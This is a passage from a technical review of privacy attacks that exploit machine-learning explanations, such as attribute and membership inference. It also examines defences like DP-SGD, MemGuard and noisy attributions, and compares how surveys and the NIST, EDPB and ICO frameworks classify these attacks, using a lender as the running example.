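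But the invented map is calculated from the prediction, so it cannot add any information about the victim's face. The improvement must come from better training of the attack network. Some of the advantage of real maps may come from this too, so the attack with invented maps is the fairer baseline for measuring what a real map reveals.

The attacker's data may have made the task easier. The paper describes dividing the photographs into training and testing sets but does not mention keeping all photographs of the same person in one set. The attack network may therefore have trained on other photographs of its victims, in which case it only had to identify faces from its training data rather than reconstruct unfamiliar ones. Explanations still helped when the attacker trained on a different collection of faces, but they helped less.

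### Inferring race and sex

Attribute inference tries to recover one hidden feature of the person whose prediction is explained. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) gave an attacker records that included race and sex, and trained an attack model to infer both from explanations. They tested Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and SmoothGrad on four datasets about income, criminal justice, law and credit. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and TPR and has a maximum of 1.

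| Explanation available to the attacker | F1, race | F1, sex |
|---|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Only the scores for race and sex | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Other features, with race and sex removed from the data | 0.83 | 0.77 |

These averages make the attacks look more successful than they are. An attack that answers "yes" for everybody has an F1 score of 2π ÷ (1 + π), where π is the share of people for whom "yes" is right. About two thirds of the people in the Adult census data are men, so calling everyone a man would score 0.80. Duddu and Boutet report that their attacks beat guessing on the attacker's own data, and that explanations revealed more than predictions did. Adding the predictions to the explanations did not help. So the explanations do leak information, but the averages alone don't show how much.

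The last row matters most in practice, because a lender may leave out race and sex to protect applicants. A model that never received these attributes can't have memorised them. Its explanation depends only on the model and the remaining features, so those features must carry the information. Oksuz and colleagues also attribute the leak to such proxies. Duddu and Boutet instead found almost no correlation between these attributes and the other features, and concluded that the attack exploits information about them that the model has memorised. Perhaps the information is in combinations of features, which pairwise correlations can miss.

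This limits what the explanation adds. An attacker who already has the applicant's other features, and data to learn from, could infer race directly from those features and would gain nothing from the lender's explanation. The explanation harms privacy when an attacker obtains it without the record, as in an intercepted letter that lists scores but not the applicant's details.

### Why passing a membership test is not enough

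An attack on an explained record can work even if the model has memorised nothing. Even if the credit-score model above had no generalisation gap and a membership attack on it had an AUC of 0.5, the letter would still reveal that the applicant earns $30,000. Zhao and colleagues tested on photographs from outside the target model's training data, and the model's accuracy did not affect the attack.

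Reducing overfitting can help the attacker. Luo and colleagues trained neural networks with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. Their attacks generally became more accurate, because dropout made the models smoother and the Shapley values easier to convert back into features. The attacker without data recovered fewer features only at the highest dropout setting, where the network no longer fitted its data properly.

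*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists overfitting among the causes of successful attribute inference, along with the sensitive attribute's influence on the output and its correlation with what the model predicts. The last two can be just as strong for a new applicant as for someone in the training data. Yeom and colleagues' proof that attribute inference implies membership inference therefore does not cover Duddu and Boutet's experiments. The proof counts only the attacker's extra success on members compared with non-members, whereas Duddu and Boutet count every correct inference.

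To find out what its letters reveal, a lender has to measure how much more someone can infer about an applicant's details with the letter than without it. A membership test does not measure this.

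## Trials of defences

A lender that wants to keep explaining its decisions can add a defence when it trains the model, returns a score, computes an explanation, or decides who may ask for one. Most trials of these defences show only that one particular attack became weaker, but an attacker who knows about the defence can often adapt the attack.

### How DP-SGD works

DP-SGD changes ordinary training so that no single record can have much influence on the model. In the standard version, which Huang and colleagues set out, the developer repeats the first five steps many times:

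1. Draw a random batch, in which every record has the same small chance q of appearing.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss for each record separately. It shows how the model's weights would have to change to fit that record better.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖ / C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to each entry, and divide by the batch size.
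5. Move the weights a small step against the result.
6. At the end, calculate the total ε for a chosen δ. For a given σ, it grows roughly in proportion to q and to the square root of the number of steps.

Suppose a borrower with six missed payments, $8,000 of debt and no income still repaid the loan. In a logistic regression, the gradient is the prediction error times the features. The model predicted a probability of default close to 1, so the error is close to 1 and the gradient is about (6, 8, 0), which has a length of 10. Clipping with C = 1 shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8, 0). An ordinary borrower's gradient might have a length of 0.3, so clipping would not change it.

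If σ is also 1, the noise on each weight is as large as any one borrower's maximum contribution. A pattern shared by a thousand borrowers in the batch adds up to more than the noise, but the noise hides the unusual borrower's contribution. This protects the people most exposed to membership inference, but it also keeps the model from learning from rare cases.

### What DP-SGD costs

The defences' measured effect on the model's accuracy ranges from no loss to the loss of most of it. The attack columns in the table give the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. They cover the pixel-deletion attack with Grad-CAM for the first study and the attack on the L1 norm of saliency maps for the second.

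| Study and data | Starting point | ε | Change in test accuracy (points) | TPR without DP | TPR with DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Random weights | 200,000 | −11 | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Random weights | 100 | −35 | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Pre-trained model | 8 | +4 | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Pre-trained model | 1 | −3 | 2.0% | 0.13% |
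| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Pre-trained model | 8 | +0.5 | 9.0% | 0.4% |
| Ezzeddine and colleagues, brainwaves | Random weights | 10 | −6 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ezzeddine and colleagues, brainwaves | Random weights | 1 | −14 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ezzeddine and colleagues, Wi-Fi signals | Random weights | 10 | −14 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ezzeddine and colleagues, Wi-Fi signals | Random weights | 1 | −60 | Not reported | Not reported |

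Both CIFAR-100 studies trained on 10,000 private images and used automatic clipping, a variant that divides each gradient by its own length plus a small constant, so C needs no tuning. They differed mainly in their starting points. Liu and colleagues trained their network from scratch with noisy steps. Its accuracy was only 45% without the defence, so a loss of 35 points left it at about 10%. Huang and colleagues started with models already trained on a large public image collection and used the noisy steps only to adapt them to a new task.

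The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of private fine-tuning, because the CIFAR-100 model trained without privacy had overfitted and its training settings favoured the attacker. Stopping training earlier might have improved accuracy and reduced leakage without any noise. At ε = 0.5, private fine-tuning again lowered accuracy, by 9 points on CIFAR-100 and 16 on house numbers. The privacy guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning images, so if a hospital pre-trains on its own patients' scans, it doesn't protect those patients.

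However, there is good evidence that the defence works. Huang and colleagues adapted the attack to the defence by giving the attacker shadow models trained with the same private method. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the attack found under 0.2% of members. The theoretical limit for δ = 0.00001 is less than 0.3%, so even a better attack could find few more. At ε = 8 the limit under a Gaussian curve is 7.8%, so the low result there depends more on which attack the researchers tried.

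Liu and colleagues tested whether the explanations were still useful by deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and measuring how quickly the model's accuracy fell. At ε = 200,000, the Grad-CAM maps were no more informative than an edge filter, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the model. Huang and colleagues did not test usefulness.

### Private training on small tables

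A lender's situation is more like that of Ezzeddine and colleagues, who had small tables of private data and no public model to start from. They trained on about 6,700 brainwave readings, and on 9,000 sets of Wi-Fi signals that indicate which building a phone is in. They combined DP-SGD with active learning, in which the developer starts with a small part of the data and repeatedly adds the records the current model is least confident about. The idea is that an attack can't expose people as members of the training data if the developer never used their records.

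Selecting records did not clearly help. On the brainwave data, DP-SGD alone gave an accuracy of 82% to 90% as ε rose from 1 to 10, and selecting records during private training gave 82% to 91%. Selecting records before private training gave only 66% to 86%. On the Wi-Fi data at ε = 1, selecting records first gave an accuracy of 47% and a precision of 23%. A model that always predicted the same building would have almost exactly these scores, because its class-weighted precision is the square of its accuracy.

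Selecting records before training also weakens the privacy guarantee. The selection depends on the private data, so removing one person's record can change which other people's records are in the training set, and the ε calculated for training doesn't cover this effect. Active learning also favours records that are hard to predict, which tend to leak most.

Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals can substantially undermine differential privacy. On the brainwave data at ε = 3, adding counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 27% to 79%. But precision barely changed, so, as in their undefended tests, the counterfactuals may only have made the attack label more records as members.

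The counterfactuals came from NICE, which builds them from real records. The privacy guarantee for the model does not cover an explainer that uses the private data again, so even a real increase would not show that private training had failed.

### Disguising the confidence scores

MemGuard adds noise to the scores that the service returns, without changing how the model is trained. The noise is designed to make the membership predictions of an attacker's classifier essentially random. The predicted label stays the same, so the model loses no accuracy.

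Liu and colleagues tested MemGuard on CIFAR-100 with a generous allowance for noise. It lowered the AUC of their explanation-guided attack from about 0.94 to between 0.872 and 0.885, depending on the explanation method. They conclude that MemGuard fails, but it roughly halved the attack's success at a low FPR. With Grad-CAM, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 5.0% to 2.4%. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, that drop reduces the attack's precision from 34% to 20%.

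Liu and colleagues say the attack still works because MemGuard does not alter the attribution maps. That can be only part of the reason, because the attacker uses a map to decide which pixels to delete but then relies on the model's scores for the altered pictures, which do pass through MemGuard. MemGuard's noise is designed to mislead a classifier that sees one set of scores, so it is probably less effective against one that tracks the scores over a long series of deletions. The true label also remains visible throughout, which is why label-only attacks work against this kind of defence. Liu and colleagues did not test the version of their attack without explanations against MemGuard, so it is unclear how much of the remaining success came from the maps.

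### Clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations

In DeepLeak, Ben Hmida and colleagues alter the explanations and leave the model and its predictions as they are. For the ten explanation methods that have adjustable settings, they search for settings that leak less, such as larger image regions for SHAP. For the other five, including saliency maps and DeepLIFT, they change the attributions directly. Applied to the loan applicant whose attributions were +0.35 for missed payments, +0.30 for debt and −0.05 for income, the procedure might run as follows:

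1. Clip every score to between −0.30 and +0.30, which gives +0.30, +0.30 and −0.05.
2. Mask scores below 0.10 by setting them to zero, which gives +0.30, +0.30 and 0.
3. Add Gaussian noise, which might give +0.26, +0.33 and +0.04.

The applicant would now read that debt mattered most and that income counted against them. In fact, missed payments mattered most, and income counted slightly in their favour.

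DeepLeak's measure of usefulness would not register either mistake. It is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly:

sensitivity = max over small changes δ of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖

Here E(x) is the explanation of record x, and a lower value counts as more useful. Stability is desirable, but a letter that gave every applicant the same three numbers would be perfectly stable without explaining any individual decision. The problem appears in Ben Hmida and colleagues' own tests on traffic signs. Clipping and masking alone made saliency maps 15% more sensitive, which they count as a loss, while adding noise turned this into an improvement of 89%.

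It is strange that noise helps, since random numbers should not make an explanation more useful. Adding fresh noise to both explanations should push them further apart. Perhaps the software divides the change by the overall size of the explanation, which noise inflates.

Ben Hmida and colleagues also considered infidelity, which checks attributions against the model's behaviour. They rejected it because its values ran from 10 to 100 for some methods and from 1,000 to 40,000 for others. That is a good reason not to use it to compare different methods, but it doesn't rule out comparing one method before and after the defence.

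### The missing adaptive attacker

The headline result is that hardening cuts leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduces usefulness by at most 3.3% on average, but the cuts in the paper's main table range from 54% to 100%. On CIFAR-10, for example, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 5.2% to 0.1% for saliency maps and from 45% to 14% for Anchors.

Part of this fall probably comes from how Ben Hmida and colleagues selected their results. They started from their most successful attack runs, then tried about 20 settings of the defence and looked for those with the lowest leakage. Comparing the best attack results from one set with the worst from another produces a drop even when the defence does nothing.

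The larger problem is that the search tests defences against a fixed attack network. That network was trained on ordinary attributions, so it may fail on clipped and noisy ones simply because they are unfamiliar, even if they still contain the information the attack needs. A real attacker could apply the same clipping, masking and noise to a shadow model's explanations and train a new network on the results. If the service draws fresh noise each time, the attacker could also request the same explanation 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the noise to a tenth. Ben Hmida and colleagues do not describe an attacker who does either.

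Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading*, re-examined five defences that have no formal privacy guarantee. They found that the original evaluations had used weak attacks, overlooked the most vulnerable records and not compared the defences with a practical form of DP-SGD. Stronger attacks aimed at vulnerable records showed about ten times as much leakage as originally reported. None of the five matched DP-SGD tuned for accuracy, even when DP-SGD's ε was so large that its formal guarantee was meaningless.

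Ben Hmida and colleagues compare DeepLeak with DP-SGD. Their table shows that DeepLeak leaks more than DP-SGD for SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM++ on all three datasets, although they write that it leaks less for several methods, including these two. With SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10, the TPR was 0.84% after hardening and 0.19% with DP-SGD. DP-SGD reduced the model's accuracy by 2.5% to 10%, while hardening did not reduce it. But hardening also leaves the predictions as leaky as before, so at best it removes the marginal leakage.

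### Leakage from privately trained models

The DP-SGD models in the same table had ε between 8 and 10, and most explanations of them leaked almost nothing. Anchors and ProtoDash still leaked heavily, which should not have happened. The first row below gives the highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% that a Gaussian curve would allow, calculated from ε and δ = 0.00001.

| | CIFAR-10 (ε = 8) | CIFAR-100 (ε = 10) | Traffic signs (ε = 9) |
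|---|---|---|---|
| Limit under a Gaussian curve | 7.8% | 14% | 10% |
| Anchors | 41.8% | 62.3% | 67.4% |
| ProtoDash | 13.8% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| LIME | 0.0% | 0.1% | 18.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

These figures do not technically violate the guarantee, because ε and δ alone allow a TPR of nearly 100% at these values. But DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise over many steps, so its curve is usually close to the Gaussian one, and the results for Anchors are several times the Gaussian limit. Ben Hmida and colleagues do not explain these results.

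ProtoDash explains a prediction by returning representative records from a dataset. If those records came from the training data, private training could not have protected them.

The Anchors result is harder to explain, because Anchors normally uses only the model's outputs on altered copies of the image. DeepLeak chose its non-members in an unusual way, so they may have come from a different image collection than the members. An Anchors explanation consists of pieces of the image, so an attack network could identify the collection from them, and differential privacy does not prevent this. There could also have been a mistake in the private training or in the calculation of ε. The low figures for other methods do not rule this out, because those attacks may have been weaker.

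The difference between collections seems the likeliest cause, since both methods that leaked on every dataset return actual image content.

### Private explanations and private counterfactuals

Patel and colleagues' method for private explanations uses part of a privacy budget each time it accesses the reference records. To make the budget last, it starts the fit from an explanation already released for a similar applicant. This uses none of the budget, and the fit then needs fewer noisy steps.

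This defence works best for ordinary applicants, who have many neighbours in the data. An unusual applicant has few, so the noise is larger relative to the information, and the lender must either use more of the privacy budget or give a worse explanation. Once the budget runs out, the lender must stop computing new explanations from the private records.

*Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (Huang, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023) tested two defences for counterfactual explanations of logistic regression models. One trains the model privately and then computes recourse (the changes that would get an applicant approved) as usual, while the other adds noise to the recourse itself. Both reduced what an attacker could infer about membership, but noisy recourse can be wrong. Suppose a lender approves applicants with debts up to $6,000 and would tell an applicant to reduce their debt to exactly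 that amount. If symmetric noise shifts the target, half of the applicants who follow the advice will still be rejected. The lender could check the noisy advice against the model and correct it, but unless the model is itself private, the correction leaks membership information again.

*Differentially Private Counterfactuals via Functional Mechanism* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses the private records only once, to build a noisy typical example of each class, and then derives counterfactuals from those examples. A lender can produce as many counterfactuals as it likes with no further loss of privacy for the people in the data. The counterfactuals are only as good as the noisy examples, though, and a typical approved borrower may be very different from anything a particular applicant could become.

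### Noise against attribute inference

None of this protects loan applicants who are not in the training data. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* compares three defences against Duddu and Boutet's attack, which infers attributes such as race and sex from explanations. The defences are training the model on synthetic data, training it with DP-SGD, and adding noise to finished explanations. The researchers tested them on four datasets with four attribution methods.

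Synthetic data reduced the attack's success in 48% of cases and DP-SGD in 44%, but both increased it in the rest. Adding noise to the explanations reduced it in 93% of cases. The largest reduction was 49%, for Integrated Gradients on the census data, which brought the attack's success down to about the level of guessing. The model's accuracy did not change, and measures of how faithfully the explanations reflected the model stayed mostly stable.

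The DP-SGD result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack was run on explanations of models that had learned almost nothing. On three of the datasets, the private models hardly did better than predicting the more common answer for everyone, and on the fourth they did worse. With the census data, for instance, accuracy was 74% to 76%, and 76% of the people earned $50,000 or less.

The attack still succeeded, which suggests that it wasn't exploiting what the model had learned. The models received race and sex as inputs, coded as 0 or 1. Integrated Gradients multiplies each score by the feature's distance from a baseline, which is often zero, so a person coded 0 for sex would get a score of exactly zero for that feature. Retraining the model doesn't change that, but adding a little noise hides it. A lender could get much the same protection by leaving the scores for race and sex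 out of the letter, although Duddu and Boutet found that the other scores can also reveal race and sex.

The study's table of running times also suggests that this attacker did not adapt. The attacker's census data comprised about 10,750 explanations, half for training the attack and half for testing it, and the table lists noise added to 5,373, exactly half. If only the test half received noise, the attack was trained on clean explanations and tested on noisy ones. Changing the amount of noise made little difference, which is consistent with this interpretation but could also mean that the noise was large enough to obscure the explanation at every setting.

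Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a more demanding attacker in *Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations*. They trained a noise generator against a network that tries to reconstruct the explained image, so each had to adapt as the other improved. Small amounts of noise reduced what the network could recover. This is better evidence, although a different kind of attacker might recover more than the one used in training.

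### Limiting queries and access

A lender can also limit who gets an explanation and how often. None of the trials above tested such limits, but the number of queries each attack needs gives some idea of how well they would work.

The label-only distance attack needs 2,500 queries per candidate, so it would take 25 days under a limit of 100 queries a day. Computing LIME from the lender's answers needs 5,000 queries and would take 50 days. An attacker with 50 accounts could do either within a day, so the limit has to apply to each person and not just to each account. The limit doesn't stop attacks that need only one explanation per candidate, such as XposedMIA or the attack on explanation norms, and it doesn't help once the lender has published a surrogate model for download.

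Checking identity is more promising. A loan applicant needs an explanation only of their own application. If the lender explains only genuine applications from people whose identity it has verified, an attacker can't submit a neighbour's details and ask for the reasons. This defence suits a lender better than a cloud service, whose customers expect to send any record they like.

Stored reports need their own protection because query limits don't help once someone has stolen a report. The lender can restrict which staff may open old reports, log each access, and delete reports when the law no longer requires it to keep them. It can also store less detail, for example a one-sentence reason instead of exact Shapley values. Access rules can't protect a letter that the applicant posts online.

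| Defence | What it protects | What it leaves open | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | People in the training data, against any attack through the model | Applicants outside the training data; explainers that use private records | Strong: a proof, and tests with adapted attacks. The cost in accuracy varies widely |
| MemGuard | Scores, against attacks that read them once | Labels, explanations and attacks that use many altered copies | Fair evidence that it is not enough, from one dataset |
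| DeepLeak's clipping, masking and noise | Attributions, against a fixed attack | Predictions; attackers who retrain or average out the noise | Weak: no adaptive attacker and a poor measure of usefulness |
| Private explanations | Records that the explainer uses, within a budget | Training data of a model trained without privacy | Strong proof, but the quality of explanations depends on the applicant |
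| Private counterfactuals | Training records, within a budget | Advice that may not lead to approval | A proof, with trials on simple models |
| Noise against attribute inference | Applicants' hidden attributes | Attackers who train on noisy explanations | Weak for race and sex; better for reconstructed pictures |
| Query limits | Models and members, against attacks that need many queries | Attacks that need one query; multiple accounts; published surrogates | No trials, only known query counts |
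| Access control over stored reports | Applicants whose explanations the lender keeps | Authorised insiders; letters that applicants share | No trials |

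## How surveys and official frameworks group the attacks

A lender needs a list of threats to test for before it can choose among these defences. Researchers and regulators have published several lists, but these differ in which attacks they include and what names they use. A lender can easily fail to test for a threat that is missing from its list or has an ambiguous name.

### The groupings side by side

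*A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2023) covers machine learning in general. Three later surveys focus on explanations. *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) sorts about 50 papers by the type of explanation the attacker exploits. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) selects 57 of 1,943 studies from 2019 to 2024 and separates deliberate attacks from accidental disclosures. In September 2026, Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and sorted them by the attacker's goal and by how the attacker gets the explanation.

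*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks of every kind on AI systems. It is the current edition of NIST AI 100-2. In December 2026, NIST's website showed no newer edition but noted an error to be corrected in a future revision.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep data protection authorities consistent across Europe, lists attacks in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion sets out how those authorities should judge a developer's claim that a model is anonymous. The EDPB (2025) repeated the list in a presentation in April 2025. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives security advice to organisations that use AI in *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, a chapter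 of its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023).

| Source | What it organises | Attacks or risks | Where attribute inference goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigaki and Garcia | More than 45 papers on machine learning in general | Membership inference, reconstruction, property inference, model extraction | Under reconstruction |
| Nguyen and colleagues | About 50 papers on explanations, up to March 2024 | Membership inference, linkage, reconstruction, attribute inference, model extraction | In its own category |
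| Allana and colleagues | 57 studies on explanations | Deliberate attacks on training data, personal attributes and models; accidental disclosure | Among the deliberate attacks |
| Oksuz and colleagues | 25 studies on explanations | Model extraction (13), membership inference (9), model inversion (4), with one study counted twice | Under inversion |
| NIST (2025) | Attacks on AI systems | Against data: reconstruction, membership inference, training-data extraction, attribute inference, property inference. Against the model: model extraction | Separate in the definitions, under reconstruction in the discussion |
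| EDPB | Tests of whether a model is anonymous | Attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation, model inversion, reconstruction | Paired with membership inference |
| ICO | Security advice | Model inversion, membership inference | Within inversion |

Some of these differences follow from the documents' purposes. The EDPB wants to know whether a model still reveals anything about the people in its training data, so it has no reason to list model extraction, which harms the model's owner. Only the two general classifications include property inference, which reveals nothing about any particular person. An example is working out what share of a lender's borrowers are women.

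Allana and colleagues add a category, accidental disclosure, that needs no attacker. For example, a lender that justifies a refusal by showing the applicant a similar past borrower's file has disclosed that file. The ICO applies similar reasoning to models that store training records by design, such as k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new case by looking up similar old ones. It treats handing over such a model as a transfer of personal data, not as a vulnerability to attack. The same reasoning should apply to explanations that return training records, although the ICO does not discuss them.

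The survey counts measure how much researchers have studied each threat, not how dangerous it is. Half of the studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed concern model extraction, and only four concern reconstructing private data. Counterfactuals appear in eight of the 25 studies, and Shapley values and raw gradients appear in six each.

The review also omits the attack by Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju that compares each explanation with its typical value for the same record. It lists influence-based explanations only under privileged access, citing Cohen and Giryes, but Shokri, Strobel and Zick identified members from training records that the service itself returned. A lender that relied on this classification could wrongly conclude that only insiders can exploit influence-based explanations.

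### Extraction and inversion

"Extraction" has at least three meanings. NIST uses "model extraction" for learning a model's architecture or parameters, and "training data extraction" for recovering training data from a generative model. The EDPB uses the word mainly for deducing personal data from the model itself, with little or no use of its query interface. If a lender reports that its model "resists extraction", the claim could mean that competitors can't copy the model, that the model doesn't reproduce its training data, or that someone who steals the weights learns nothing about borrowers.

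Copying a model can mean extracting it exactly or building a copy that always gives the same answers. NIST cites work by Jagielski and colleagues showing that the first is impossible and the second is computationally prohibitive. Those results are about complex models in the worst case, so they don't show that a simple model, such as one a lender might use, is safe from copying. A single gradient can reveal all the weights of a linear model, and Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees exactly from counterfactuals.

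The ICO describes model inversion as an attack in which someone who already has some personal data about people in the training set infers more about them. In one of its two examples, an attacker who knew patients' demographic details could infer their genetic markers from a drug-dosing model. Most researchers would call this attribute inference. In the other, attackers reconstructed faces from a face-recognition system, and human reviewers matched the reconstructions to the right people with 95% accuracy.

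NIST uses "model inversion" only for attacks like the second one, and notes that they recover a typical member of a class rather than an actual training record. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a typical member is recognisable. The lender's model has two classes, people who repaid and people who defaulted, so a typical defaulter would reveal little about any actual borrower.

Oksuz and colleagues use "inversion" more broadly, for recovering all or part of any private record, including a loan applicant's, so they count attribute inference as partial inversion. This grouping makes sense because both attacks aim to recover private details, but it can obscure whose details they are. Evaluations of attribute inference should therefore specify whether the people concerned were in the training data.

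### Reasons for and against grouping

NIST lists query access as the capability attackers need for membership inference, reconstruction, property inference and model extraction. Anyone who can send applications to the lender and read the answers can attempt any of these attacks, so it makes sense to assess them together.

One attack can also enable another. According to NIST, model extraction is often a step towards attacks that require knowledge of the model's weights, and membership inference is a building block for training-data extraction. For example, an attacker can make a language model generate thousands of passages and use a membership test to pick out the ones it memorised. Model extraction's role in enabling other attacks is a better reason to include it among privacy attacks than the precedent in earlier literature, which is the reason both Nguyen and colleagues and Oksuz and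 colleagues give.

Shared defences are a weaker reason to group the attacks together. Differential privacy limits membership inference and reconstruction of training records, but NIST notes that it doesn't guarantee protection against model extraction and that it was ineffective against property inference in several papers.

The strongest reason for separating the attacks is that they harm different parties. Model extraction harms the lender, membership inference harms past borrowers, and reconstructing an explained record harms the applicant. A lender could protect its own trade secrets well and still expose its borrowers and applicants.

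The attacks' results are also not comparable, so averaging them into one privacy score would be meaningless. Oksuz and colleagues give the example of a copied model with 93% fidelity, a membership attack with an AUC of 0.93, and a reconstructed image with a similarity score of 0.90. If the lender approves 93% of applicants, a copy that approves everyone has 93% fidelity without distinguishing between applicants at all, whereas an AUC of 0.93 indicates a strong attack.

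Even query counts are not comparable across attacks, because one answer may contain a single number or hundreds, and one request for a LIME explanation can make the service run its model thousands of times. Grouping the attacks helps in making a checklist, but each attack needs its own measure of success.

### Five routes to an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by six things:

(G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q)

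G is the attacker's goal, K_M is what the attacker knows about the model, and O is the prediction that the service returns. A_E is how the attacker gets the explanation, K_D is the attacker's other data, and Q covers the number of queries and whether the attacker can adapt them along the way. Two attacks are comparable only if they match on the factors that matter for the goal.

For A_E, they distinguish five routes:

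| Route | How the lender's explanation reaches the attacker | Controls that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | The attacker submits an application and receives an explanation | Less detailed explanations, identity checks and query limits |
| Attacker-derived | The attacker computes an explanation from the lender's predictions or from a copy of the model | Protection of the predictions themselves |
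| Secondary disclosure | The attacker steals, intercepts or finds another applicant's letter | Secure storage, access rules and short retention |
| Privileged access | An employee or auditor uses the model or its training data | Limits on internal access |
| Released global artefact | The attacker downloads a surrogate model that the lender published | A privacy test before publication |

An attack can use more than one route. In Luo and colleagues' attack, the adversary first submits applications to learn how Shapley values relate to features, which is the target-released route. They then apply that knowledge to a victim's letter obtained through secondary disclosure. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend naming three roles: the caller who sends the query, the data subject whose record the explanation concerns, and the adversary. In the first stage of Luo and colleagues' attack, the adversary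 is the caller and can use their own details. An identity check would stop them from asking about the victim, but not from learning how to infer features from the victim's letter.

A successful attack by the attacker-derived route is evidence about the lender's predictions and not about its decision to explain them.

### Reporting rules

To make future studies easier to compare, Oksuz and colleagues recommend that each one report:

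1. The asset at risk and exactly what the attack produces.
2. What the attacker knows about the model, separately from what the service predicts.
3. The explanation and the route by which the attacker gets it.
4. Whether the caller, data subject and adversary are the same party.
5. The attacker's other data and how well its distribution matches the target's.
6. The number of requests and, where it matters, how many model evaluations they trigger.
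7. The result of the same attack with predictions only.
8. A suitable metric, such as the TPR at a low FPR for membership inference, or fidelity at each number of queries for model extraction.
9. How results vary between records, model types and kinds of data.
10. The defences tested and the routes they leave open.

The seventh rule isolates marginal leakage. A study that follows only the other nine can still fail to show that the explanation helped the attack.

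Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, who wrote the review, also wrote XposedMIA with four others. It came out two months after the review and is not independent support for the review's concerns about explanations. In XposedMIA, Hamdache and colleagues clearly describe the explanation, its route and the attacker's data. But they do not include the matched attack on predictions or the TPR at a low FPR that the seventh and eighth rules call for.

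The ten rules cover whether the attacker's data resembles the target's, but not whether the members and non-members in the final test come from the same source. Checking this would have caught some of the field's worst errors. A study could follow all ten rules even if its attack only recognised which collection a picture came from, which a blind test would detect.

The review also repeats published results with fairly little scrutiny. It includes DeepLeak's comparison with earlier attacks, although those attacks were run against different models. It also includes the gain in accuracy that Ezzeddine and colleagues reported from counterfactuals. It warns that their work is a preprint with a different evaluation protocol, but doesn't mention that precision barely changed.

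### What privacy evaluations test

NIST names two open libraries for membership inference, TensorFlow Privacy and ML Privacy Meter. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM started, also implements attribute inference, model inversion and model extraction. The standard membership attacks in such libraries use a model's predictions or loss. To test an explanation, a developer would have to add it to the attack's inputs and compare the results with and without it.

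NIST also describes privacy auditing, which measures how much a training method leaks in practice. The auditor puts canaries, artificial records that are easy to recognise, into the training data and then tries to detect them in the finished model. The limit that differential privacy places on membership inference, rearranged, turns the result into a lower bound on ε:

ε ≥ log((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

Suppose a lender adds invented borrowers (canaries) to its training data who each missed 40 payments but repaid their loans. If an attack detects half of them at an FPR of 1%, and δ is negligible, ε is at least log(50), or 3.9, before allowing for sampling error. A lender that had claimed ε = 1 would have made a mistake in its training code or its calculations. The auditor could also measure the effect of explanations by running the audit once with predictions alone and once with both predictions and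 explanations. A low result would not prove that ε is small, since a better attack might detect more canaries.

Audits are useful partly because the ε that developers calculate is often a loose upper limit on privacy loss. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, a value at which the formal guarantee rules out very little.

Language models pose a different problem because a chatbot may recite its training data to any user. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), for example, Google's researchers gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a training document and checked whether it continued with the next 50. This tests what the EDPB calls regurgitation, not membership inference or explanations. A model could pass the test while still giving unusually high probabilities to text it trained on.

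Of the official documents, the ICO's audit toolkit *Information security and integrity* most directly asks organisations to consider explanations. It asks them to weigh explainability against security, on the grounds that a more explainable model is at greater risk of inversion and membership inference. This reasoning is too simple, because a small logistic regression is much easier to explain than a large neural network but usually memorises less about individual borrowers. Oksuz and colleagues found no general rule that more informative explanations leak more. The ICO's main guidance is more cautious and describes the likelihood and severity of these risks as debated.

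The EDPB's test for anonymity implicitly covers explanations, because an explanation is an output from a query. Before accepting that a model is anonymous, an authority should have evidence that no such output relates to the people in the training data.

### Tests for a lender that returns a score and a counterfactual

A lender in the EU that gives every declined applicant a score and a counterfactual can't avoid the privacy risk by refusing to explain its decisions. The EDPB notes that people subject to automated decisions must receive meaningful information about the logic involved, and Hamdache and colleagues point out that US law also requires reasons for refusing credit. But meaningful information need not include an exact counterfactual, so the lender has some choice about how much detail to give.

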